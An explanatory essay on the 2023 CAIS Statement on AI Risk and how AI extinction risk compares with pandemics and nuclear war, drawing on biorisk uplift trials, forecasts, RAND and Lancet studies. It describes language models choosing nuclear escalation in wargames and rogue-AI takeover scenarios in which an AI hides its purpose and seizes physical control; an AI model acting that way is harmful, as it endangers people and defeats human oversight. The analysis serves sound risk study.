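# The Center for AI Safety's comparison of AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war

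## What does the 2023 statement say about AI, pandemics and nuclear war?

The Statement on AI Risk is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the dangers of AI, published it on 30 May 2023 with the signatures of several hundred scientists, executives and public figures.

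That is the whole text. It gives no probability, date or policy, and it links AI to pandemics and nuclear war with the word "alongside". A reader can take the word to mean that AI deserves as much attention as the other two, is about as big a danger, is a separate danger with its own causes, or could be countered by similar measures. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest.

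### Why one sentence, and who signed it

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought a single sentence would draw wider agreement than a long letter. WRAL TechWire reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), credited him on the day of release. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The preamble to CAIS's *Statement on AI Risk* says more mildly that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks". CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know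 it, and so on. Widespread private worry does not meet that standard, but a public list of names comes much closer. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) quoted Hendrycks calling the list a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their concerns only in private.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a longer letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but few of them worked at the leading labs. Meyer (2023), writing for Fortune magazine in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about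 where we need the pause". Hendrycks explained to Fortune that with a longer text "people might object to small details". He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions".

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the brief statement does not specify what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do so. Meyer suspected that this lack of detail itself appealed to AI executives because it left their options open. Signing therefore commits a person only to the view that preventing extinction from AI should be among the world's priorities. The list of signatories does not show how likely each of them thinks extinction is, or in what respect they think AI resembles a pandemic.

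Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, head the list of signatories. Altman signed too, as did the chief executives of two other leading AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also signed by some people who work on pandemics or nuclear weapons. They include Stephen Luby, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, and Leonid Chindelevitch, who lectures on the epidemiology of infectious disease at Imperial College London. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, signed as well. So did Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had been responsible for defense programs against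 nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. At least some specialists were therefore willing to sign a statement that names AI alongside their own subject. Their signatures don't show what either profession thinks as a whole, because CAIS was gathering supporters rather than conducting a poll.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign. Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research at the time and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign either. Two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, are on the longer list of signatories. The chief executives of Google and Microsoft, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella, did not sign, although senior colleagues of both men did, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023),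 a reprint of the Washington Post's report.

The statement had more than 350 signatories on the day of release and roughly 690 by October 2024. The later figure is a count of the listed names, since CAIS gives no total. The earlier one may understate early support. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter on CAIS's announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, complained that the organizers had published no new signatures since at least the day before the launch. CAIS says it confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact.

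### Extinction and lesser disasters

Several terms for very large dangers are easily confused. Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to vast numbers of people, whether or not humanity recovers. Societal-scale risk, the term used in the Statement, is broader still and covers dangers to whole societies, which need not kill many people. Meyer's example was social media, which he thought weakened social bonds and harmed young people's mental health.

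The Statement uses the word "extinction" only for AI. It describes pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale risks", a broader category that also includes extinction from AI, as the word "other" indicates. Most pandemics fall far short of extinction. COVID-19 killed millions of people in a world of about eight billion. Many nuclear wars would fall short of it too. The only wartime nuclear attacks so far, in 1945, destroyed two cities, and a far larger exchange could still leave survivors in countries distant from the targets. The Statement therefore places the worst possible outcome of AI alongside the full range of outcomes of pandemics and nuclear war, which may include extinction.

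One Alignment Forum reader thought this made the comparison a mistake. The commenter argues that nuclear war cannot cause extinction, so it is "not properly alongside" extinction from AI, and that engineered pandemics might eventually be able to cause extinction but are a less urgent worry. The commenter gives no evidence for the claim about nuclear war. The objection also works only if "alongside" means "equally severe". A government can pay for flood defenses and vaccine stocks from one budget without assuming that floods and epidemics kill the same number of people.

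### Four readings of "alongside"

The grammar of the sentence favors reading it as a claim about priority, because its predicate is "should be a global priority". If this means *equal priority*, governments should work as hard to prevent extinction from AI as they do to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. A state with an agency that watches for new viruses and diplomats who negotiate over warheads would build something comparable for AI. Hendrycks asked for roughly this in the press release when he called for "the same level of effort" that the world had given to nuclear risk. On a weaker reading, AI is one of several global priorities, with no rank specified. When Hendrycks responded on Twitter to the worry that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms such as algorithmic bias and misinformation, he said that handling several risks is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", which fits both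 readings equally well.

*Similar size* is a claim about the dangers themselves, such as the claim that AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone this century. But "size" is ambiguous, because it can mean how likely a disaster is, how many people it would kill, or the two multiplied together. Suppose one danger has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, and another has a 1-in-10 chance of killing 80 million. Multiplying chance by deaths gives eight million expected deaths for each, yet the second is a hundred times as likely and would leave about 99 percent of humanity alive. A person who calls two risks similar in size has to say which of these quantities is similar. Size also doesn't settle priority, since a smaller danger may deserve more effort if it is cheap to reduce or if hardly anyone is working on it.

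Items in a list are ordinarily different things, so "alongside" can imply that AI is a separate cause of danger from pandemics and nuclear war. The clearest example is rogue AI, a system that pursues its own goals outside human control and could do harm without terrorists or a military using it. But Hendrycks himself did not treat the three risks as separate. Bova reports an email in which Hendrycks described many ways AI could endanger whole societies, including its use to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Deaths from such a weapon would count under both AI and pandemics. Weeks later, Hendrycks and two CAIS colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats AI as a possible cause of both pandemics and war.

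People who want to know what to do about AI may take the Statement to suggest *similar remedies*. The week before it came out, Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed an international organization for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear technology. The new organization would inspect AI systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use. Hendrycks told the Washington Post that the problem might call for "ambitious global coordination", possibly with lessons from nuclear nonproliferation and pandemic prevention. He added in an email to Vincent, quoted in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that people should see an AI arms race as dangerous, just as they recognize that a nuclear arms race is bad for the world. None of this depends on how large the risk from AI is, since inspections might work well against a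 small danger and fail against a large one.

Even readers who welcomed the Statement disagreed about what it was comparing. CAIS posted the same announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing the most good, and several comments discussed why it had left out climate change. One reader's concern was priority: the world was doing a good job on climate but neglecting pandemics and nuclear risk, so giving AI the same attention as those two would be little comfort. Another approved of the omission because AI, like biological and nuclear dangers, involves far fewer actors than climate change and often has a more abrupt onset, which affects the choice of remedies. A third thought the omission was tactically sound because many people would refuse to put extinction from AI "on par with climate",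 which sounds like a ranking by size. Forum comments are weak evidence of how the general public understood the Statement, but they show that people already inclined to agree with it interpreted the comparison in different ways.

### From "alongside" to "on par"

CAIS narrowed the statement's meaning the same day in a press release headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". "On scale with" compares the sizes of the risks, which the statement's "alongside" does not. The headline also omits pandemics.

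The phrase is ambiguous even as a claim about size. If it compares outcomes, it understates the danger, because extinction would be worse than any nuclear war that left survivors. Comparing probabilities would require estimates for both AI and nuclear war, and the press release contains neither.

Many news reports also described AI's risk as on par with that of nuclear war. The Washington Post's story ran in The Spokesman-Review under a headline that put AI's risk of extinction "on par with nukes" and attributed the view to "tech leaders". Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* attributed the same claim to industry leaders, a few lines above the sentence they had signed. Roose included pandemics, but he too wrote that the leaders wanted society to regard AI as a risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The reporters may have taken this from the press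 release, or "on par" may just be headline shorthand. Either way, the stories credited the signatories with a judgment about the size of the risk that was not in the statement. Some signatories surely held that view, but their signatures are not evidence of it.

Other outlets stayed closer to the statement's wording. The headline of Vincent's story for the Australian broadcaster ABC called the risk "a global priority like pandemics and nuclear war". The Decoder's *Existential risk* described a call to take extreme AI risks "as seriously as nuclear war". Both phrases concern how much attention AI should get, so both can be fair summaries even if the risk from AI turns out to be smaller or larger than that from nuclear war.

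### The reasons CAIS gave

The body of the press release bases its argument on history rather than estimates. It begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He later recalled that "we knew the world would not be the same", and he went on to call for international coordination to avoid nuclear war. Hendrycks said that nuclear scientists had discussed the issues "before the creation of the atomic bomb", and he wanted the same kind of discussion about AI now.

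Pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", Hendrycks said, and he argued for building safeguards and institutions for AI before it could take the world by surprise in the same way. He did not ask anyone to drop more immediate concerns, which he said included malicious use (people deliberately using AI to cause harm), misinformation and disempowerment. The Center for AI Safety repeated this point in its newsletter a week later and added that some measures would address many AI risks at once. It gave the example of legal liability for developers, which could cover harms from copyright infringement to the creation of chemical weapons.

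CAIS also found a reason for hope in nuclear history. Hendrycks said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI would take global action, and that the world had already "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war".

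## How does the Overview say AI could cause a pandemic or a war?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI into four causes: malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AI. An AI race is competition that pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or to hand decisions over to them. Organizational risks are accidents at the companies that build and run AI. The paper puts bioterrorism under malicious use and war under the AI race, so in both cases the harm starts with human choices, and AI makes it more likely or worse.

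The Overview addresses a general audience and argues mostly from history and invented scenarios. It explains how AI could cause each disaster but doesn't estimate the probability.

### More people who could make a pathogen

A few decades ago, only a handful of top scientists could make a new virus. By 2023, according to the Overview, about 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, a figure it takes from a 2022 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt. The tools are getting cheaper, and AI assistants could supply expertise to people without training. The more people who can make a pathogen, the more likely it is that one of them wants to release it. Some groups want mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, hoped to bring about the end of the world. A contagious pathogen can also spread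 faster than people can respond. The Overview cites omicron, a variant of COVID-19 that infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

AI might also make weapons deadlier. In 2022, researchers took an AI system built to design safe drugs and rewarded it for toxicity instead. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though these were only computer designs that someone would still have had to make.

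In the Overview's bioterrorism story, an extremist group has tried for years to engineer a virus and failed for lack of expertise. A company's biology model leaks, the group uses it, and millions die. That death toll is on the scale of COVID-19's and far short of extinction. The Overview says that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, but it doesn't explain how a pathogen would reach everyone, a problem RAND researchers later studied.

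The Overview says the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions or billions "is proportional to the number of people with the skills" and access to create one. If AI increases that number by orders of magnitude, the risk grows by the same factor.

This holds only if nothing else changes. The expected number of successful attacks is a product:

people able to make a pathogen × share of them who would try to use it × chance that an attempt succeeds

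In an invented example, 30,000 people are able to carry out an attack, 1 in 100,000 of them tries in a given decade, and 1 attempt in 10 succeeds, so the expected number of attacks is 0.03 per decade. With 300,000 people and the same rates, it is 0.3, the tenfold rise that proportionality predicts. But if the 270,000 newcomers, who depend on what an AI system tells them, succeed only 1 time in 100, they add 0.027, and the total risk doesn't quite double. Proportionality can also underestimate the increase, because years of scientific training may filter out people who want to commit mass murder. If the newcomers were as competent as the experts and three times as likely to try, the risk would rise 28-fold.

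A simple 2020 model in *Who Should We Fear More* gives another reason not to judge the risk just by counting potential attackers. It treats an attack as a series of steps. Weak actors far outnumber powerful ones but are less likely to complete each step, and this disadvantage compounds, so a successful attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor. If a novice has a 50 percent chance at each step and an expert has a 90 percent chance, then over ten steps the novice succeeds about once in 1,000 tries and the expert about once in three. One expert is then as dangerous as about 350 equally malicious novices. With only three steps, one expert is as dangerous as about six. AI would therefore change this comparison most by removing steps, but modest help at each step would also compound. If AI raised the novice's chance from 50 to 60 percent at each of ten steps, the novice would be about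 six times as likely to succeed.

Trained scientists might use the help too, not only novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used its chatbot Claude for worrying biology research. The cases show trained people bringing risky work to an AI system, but they are poor evidence about terrorism because such research doesn't require hostile intent.

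### What AI has done for non-experts so far

Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives a person "uplift", and they can measure it by giving one group AI and another group only the internet. The early results were unimpressive. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues judged the existing studies immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models of the day posed no immediate risk. OpenAI's trial of the same year fits that verdict. It compared 100 people, half of them experts and half students, and found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant, according to the survey of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

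Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Non-experts now gain a lot from that knowledge when planning experiments. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. Because this figure compares odds rather than probabilities, it would imply a success rate of about 34 percent with AI if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded.

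In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

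All of that is desk work, and the largest public test in a real laboratory produced a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no lab experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all participants worked alone in a fully equipped lab, without instruction, on tasks that together imitate making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

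With so few successes, the comparison could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before they failed. Between week two and week eight, though, they became less confident that the models were useful, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

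One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the feel for lab work that people acquire only by doing it. If that is the main barrier, better chatbots may not help much. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, offered a different explanation. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, read the participants' chat logs and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one central task, only 29 of the 77 people in the AI group had a workable plan when they made their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable plan could be as high as 41 percent. Those 29 may have been more able to begin with, so the others might not have matched that rate even with better advice. The team found that the 2026 models no longer make several of the important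 mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, also written for SecureBio, warns biosecurity professionals against relying on lab inexperience for protection.

The reanalysis makes it unsafe to assume that the 2025 result still holds, but it doesn't show how much a novice would gain today. Measuring that would require another large lab trial with current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a much more limited test. It was a small comparison of Reflection's Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, in which novices only wrote plans, and the result was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, concludes that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical lab work, which seems about right for now.

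None of this comes near the orders of magnitude in the Overview, which describes what AI assistants could do in future. The trials also cover only part of the calculation. The lab trial supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain unnoticed, and no trial can measure how many people would want to attack.

### How a malfunction could become a war

The path to war needs nobody who wants a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues begin with autonomous weapons, which find, choose and kill human targets without a person's decision. Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die, and a country that can send machines loses some of that restraint. (The effect could also run the other way, since a country that loses a drone has less to avenge than one that loses a pilot.)

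AI-assisted cyberattacks could also lead to war. In 2015 Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. Such attacks are rare because they invite a military response. If AI helps attackers hide their identity, they have less reason to fear retaliation, and a victim who guesses wrong may strike back at an uninvolved country.

The Overview warns mainly that AI makes combat too fast for people to keep up with, which puts pressure on each military to let machines respond on their own. If both sides do so, one error can set off a chain of attacks and counterattacks before anyone can step in. The Overview calls this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market soon recovered, but cities destroyed in a flash war would not.

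The Overview's other precedent is a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov, the officer watching the system, to pass the warning on, and a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. The Overview says that with an AI in control, the alarm "could have triggered a nuclear war". That depends on the AI, because a system programmed to wait for confirmation from a second sensor would also have held back, and a more obedient officer might not have. The case is a good argument against removing the last independent check, but a weaker argument that the check must be human.

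Since 2024 several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the most elaborate experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and Claude in 86 percent. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 used these weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, although the scenarios also differed in other ways. No model made a concession in more than 300 turns, though the options ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender.

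All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through a simulated accident. The software occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one and told only the side whose move it had changed. In one of those games GPT-5.2 had meant to issue a final nuclear warning, and in the other it had already ordered a wider nuclear campaign. These two games are the closest the experiment came to a flash war, and they suggest that accidents are most dangerous when the players have already escalated most of the way to all-out war.

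The percentages are weak evidence about a real crisis because Payne built a contest with winners and losers, gave one of the two countries a risk-tolerant leader, and had no humans play the same games for comparison. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues did include human experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne says it found the models "significantly more aggressive" than the humans. But Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), wrote only that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and shift with the details of the scenario. Escalation also varies by model. In earlier work cited in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

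None of these experiments involved a real command system. Payne notes that defense ministries are exploring AI as an aid to human judgment in crises. A person would still make the decision, as Petrov did, though the AI's advice might be hawkish. A flash war requires militaries to go further and let AI act on its own. The Overview says competition might lead them to do so.

### Gambling with extinction to avoid defeat

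Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who believe that a new use of AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, perhaps even extinction, but that holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. The authors say that rational actors may take the 10 percent risk. In one version, the leaders give weapons more autonomy and may lose control of them. In the other, they automate bioweapons research and may leak a deadly pathogen and cause a pandemic.

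Whether leaders should accept a 10 percent risk of extinction to avoid a 99 percent risk of defeat depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. If accepting removes all chance of defeat, it has the lower expected loss only when extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad (0.99 ÷ 0.10). A leader who cares only about his own country, and expects defeat to destroy it, may see the two losses as nearly equal and accept. One who counts every life equally will refuse, because extinction would kill 80 times as many people as even a defeat that killed an entire nation of 100 million.

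The gamble looks worse once the rival reasons in the same way. Two independent 10 percent risks make a joint risk of 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), and neither side gains the advantage it was after. Suppose that both leaders rate extinction as three times as bad as defeat, that evenly matched sides each have a 50 percent chance of losing, and that a side that refuses alone loses 99 percent of the time. With defeat counted as a loss of 1, a leader's expected losses are:

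| | Rival refuses | Rival takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader refuses** | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| **Leader takes the risk** | 0.30 | 0.98 |

The leader does better by taking the risk, whatever the rival does. Yet if both take it, each expects to lose 0.98, almost twice as much as if both refuse. The Overview calls this a collective action problem and concludes that rivals need to cooperate. An agreement would benefit both sides here, but only if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

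The 10 and 99 percent figures are invented, and few leaders will be that sure of defeat. But leaders have accepted large risks before. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

### AI as an amplifier

Near the end of the Overview, Hendrycks and colleagues describe how their four causes can worsen one another. A company racing its competitors might spend less on security, and a leaked model might then reach a terrorist. An arms race could fill arsenals with autonomous weapons, which would make any later loss of control deadlier. They write that many existential risks could come from "AIs amplifying existing concerns", such as bioterrorism and war.

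This overlap makes it hard to read the Statement as a list of separate causes. Anyone who adds up the dangers will count an AI-assisted pandemic twice, and would do the same with a nuclear war that began with an automated false alarm. The overlap fits better with the view that the dangers call for similar remedies. The measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose against AI-assisted bioterrorism include early detection of outbreaks and better protective equipment, which would also help against a natural virus.

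Rogue AI is the clearest candidate for a danger separate from pandemics and war, but even it would need a way to kill people. An obvious one would be the weapons that militaries had already handed over to it.

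## Is AI a separate risk of similar size to pandemics and nuclear war?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, examines three ways an AI might kill everyone. Two of them are nuclear weapons and disease, so the study bears on both how large the risk from AI is and how separate it is from the risks of nuclear war and pandemics.

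### Could an AI kill everyone?

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. As Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American, they defined extinction as the death of every human, not the collapse of civilization. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, leaving its motive aside.

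An AI probably couldn't cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has just over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. This gives some support to the Alignment Forum commenter who objected that nuclear war cannot cause extinction, though it doesn't show that extinction is impossible.

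The team considered a pandemic a plausible but very difficult route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Even so, the team wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", as the technology news site The Sociable reported.

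The third route was geoengineering, meaning deliberately heating the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable even if AI sped it up, but a deliberate industrial effort hidden from international monitors might leave none. The authors called this "a true extinction threat". This scenario counted most against their hypothesis, and it involved neither pandemics nor nuclear war, the two risks that the Statement names alongside AI.

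The team concluded that an AI could carry out such a plan only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the physical systems involved, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept working after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer thinks somebody could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. But he says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which would rule out the Overview's flash war as a way to kill everyone.

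A search of three scenarios can refute the team's hypothesis but can't confirm it, because there may be a fourth that nobody examined. The team also didn't estimate how likely an AI is to acquire the four capabilities, or to want to use them. Their work helps to show what AI could do with particular weapons, but not whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than nuclear war.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the team had tested the wrong thing, because an AI would not need to kill everyone in one campaign. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

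This is a good objection to judging each weapon by whether it could kill everyone. An AI in permanent control would also be an existential catastrophe even if it let people live. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would likewise need machines or people to enforce its orders. The Observatory suggests that it could win people over through the media or hire them. It would then still need persuasion and physical control, two of RAND's four requirements, so the disagreement is mostly about how hard those are to get. The Observatory concedes that calculation can do little to settle it.

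### What the forecasters thought

Vermeer doubts that forecasts of extinction are very useful for policy, but any comparison of likelihood has to rely on them because there are no past human extinctions to count.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, collected forecasts for all three dangers in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 80 experts from fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, a slightly looser test than RAND's. These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

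| | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| **Nuclear war** | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| **Engineered pathogens** | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The order changes because they seem to have expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in 50 nuclear catastrophes, though these ratios are rough because they come from dividing one median by another. A hostile AI might hunt down survivors, whereas nuclear weapons can cause great destruction without anyone doing that.

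Whether the risks are similar in size therefore depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters also gave natural pathogens a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which brings the total for pandemics to 1.8 percent. The figure for AI is 2.13 percent, and the figure for nuclear war is about double either of them. Those are similar sizes for estimates this uncertain, but the superforecasters rated AI 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

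The experts also put AI first, but their figures are harder to compare because AI specialists estimated the AI risk and nuclear specialists estimated the nuclear risk. If pessimists about AI are especially likely to study its risks, the experts' column will overstate the gap between AI and nuclear war. The superforecasters' columns avoid this problem because the same group judged every danger. However, the institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey because it worried that an open discussion might spread dangerous ideas.

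Neither group has shown that it can predict events decades away. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with "short time horizons", as the institute puts it in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They also made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the forecasts don't reflect advances in AI since then.

More recent estimates are mostly personal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. As Anderson (2026) points out in *Is The World Ending?*, that is over three times the chance the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. Other well-known estimates are for different outcomes. Dario Amodei gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, and Elon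 Musk gave a 20 percent chance of "annihilation".

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the probability of doom from AI, including 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun considers any number a wild guess, but he usefully compares AI with another danger, saying that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### How the Lancet Commission compared them

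In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet published a study of 17 threats to human health between 2025 and 2100. It attributed "extinction potential" to two of them, malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine. The commissioners had no past extinctions to study, so they relied on experts and superforecasters. According to Anderson, they used the tournament's odds of extinction from AI, rounded to 0.4 percent for superforecasters and 3 percent for AI specialists.

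The Commission also estimated how much harm governments could avoid, measured in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For every threat, it modeled a plausible best case and a plausible worst case and counted the difference as avoidable harm. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports a difference of 10.4 billion years for malicious AI and 9.35 billion for nuclear war. COVID-19 caused the loss of roughly half a billion healthy years, so the avoidable harm is equivalent to about 21 such pandemics for malicious AI and 19 for nuclear war.

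On this measure, the risks from AI and nuclear war are almost the same size. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, but the Commission's figures also include disasters that leave survivors. The Commission calculated that action against nuclear war could prevent about 133 million deaths. It forecasts a peak population of 9.5 billion, so the superforecasters' 0.074 percent chance of nuclear extinction comes to only 7 million expected deaths, and the nuclear experts' 0.55 percent comes to 52 million. On either estimate, wars that fall short of extinction must account for most of the 133 million.

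Obesity had a larger total than either nuclear war or AI, at 23.1 billion years. It is already causing harm and will almost certainly continue to, while the totals for nuclear war and AI are large because a small probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. The Commission called its conclusion about that combination "tenuous", according to Cribb (2026) in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*.

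Calling nuclear war a potential cause of extinction doesn't necessarily contradict RAND. Vermeer's team thought some people would probably survive a nuclear war, as did forecasters who put the chance of extinction well under 1 percent. The Commission was concerned about famine, which would reach countries far from the fighting. It also counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, which are evidence that a war could start by mistake but not that it would kill everyone.

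Pandemics did not get the same label, mainly because of how the Commission drew its categories. Its pandemic category covers only natural outbreaks, which humanity has always survived. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, quotes the commissioners' description of malicious AI as "including using AI to create new bioweapons". The pathogens most likely to threaten extinction therefore fall under AI. An engineered virus made without help from AI seems to fit neither category.

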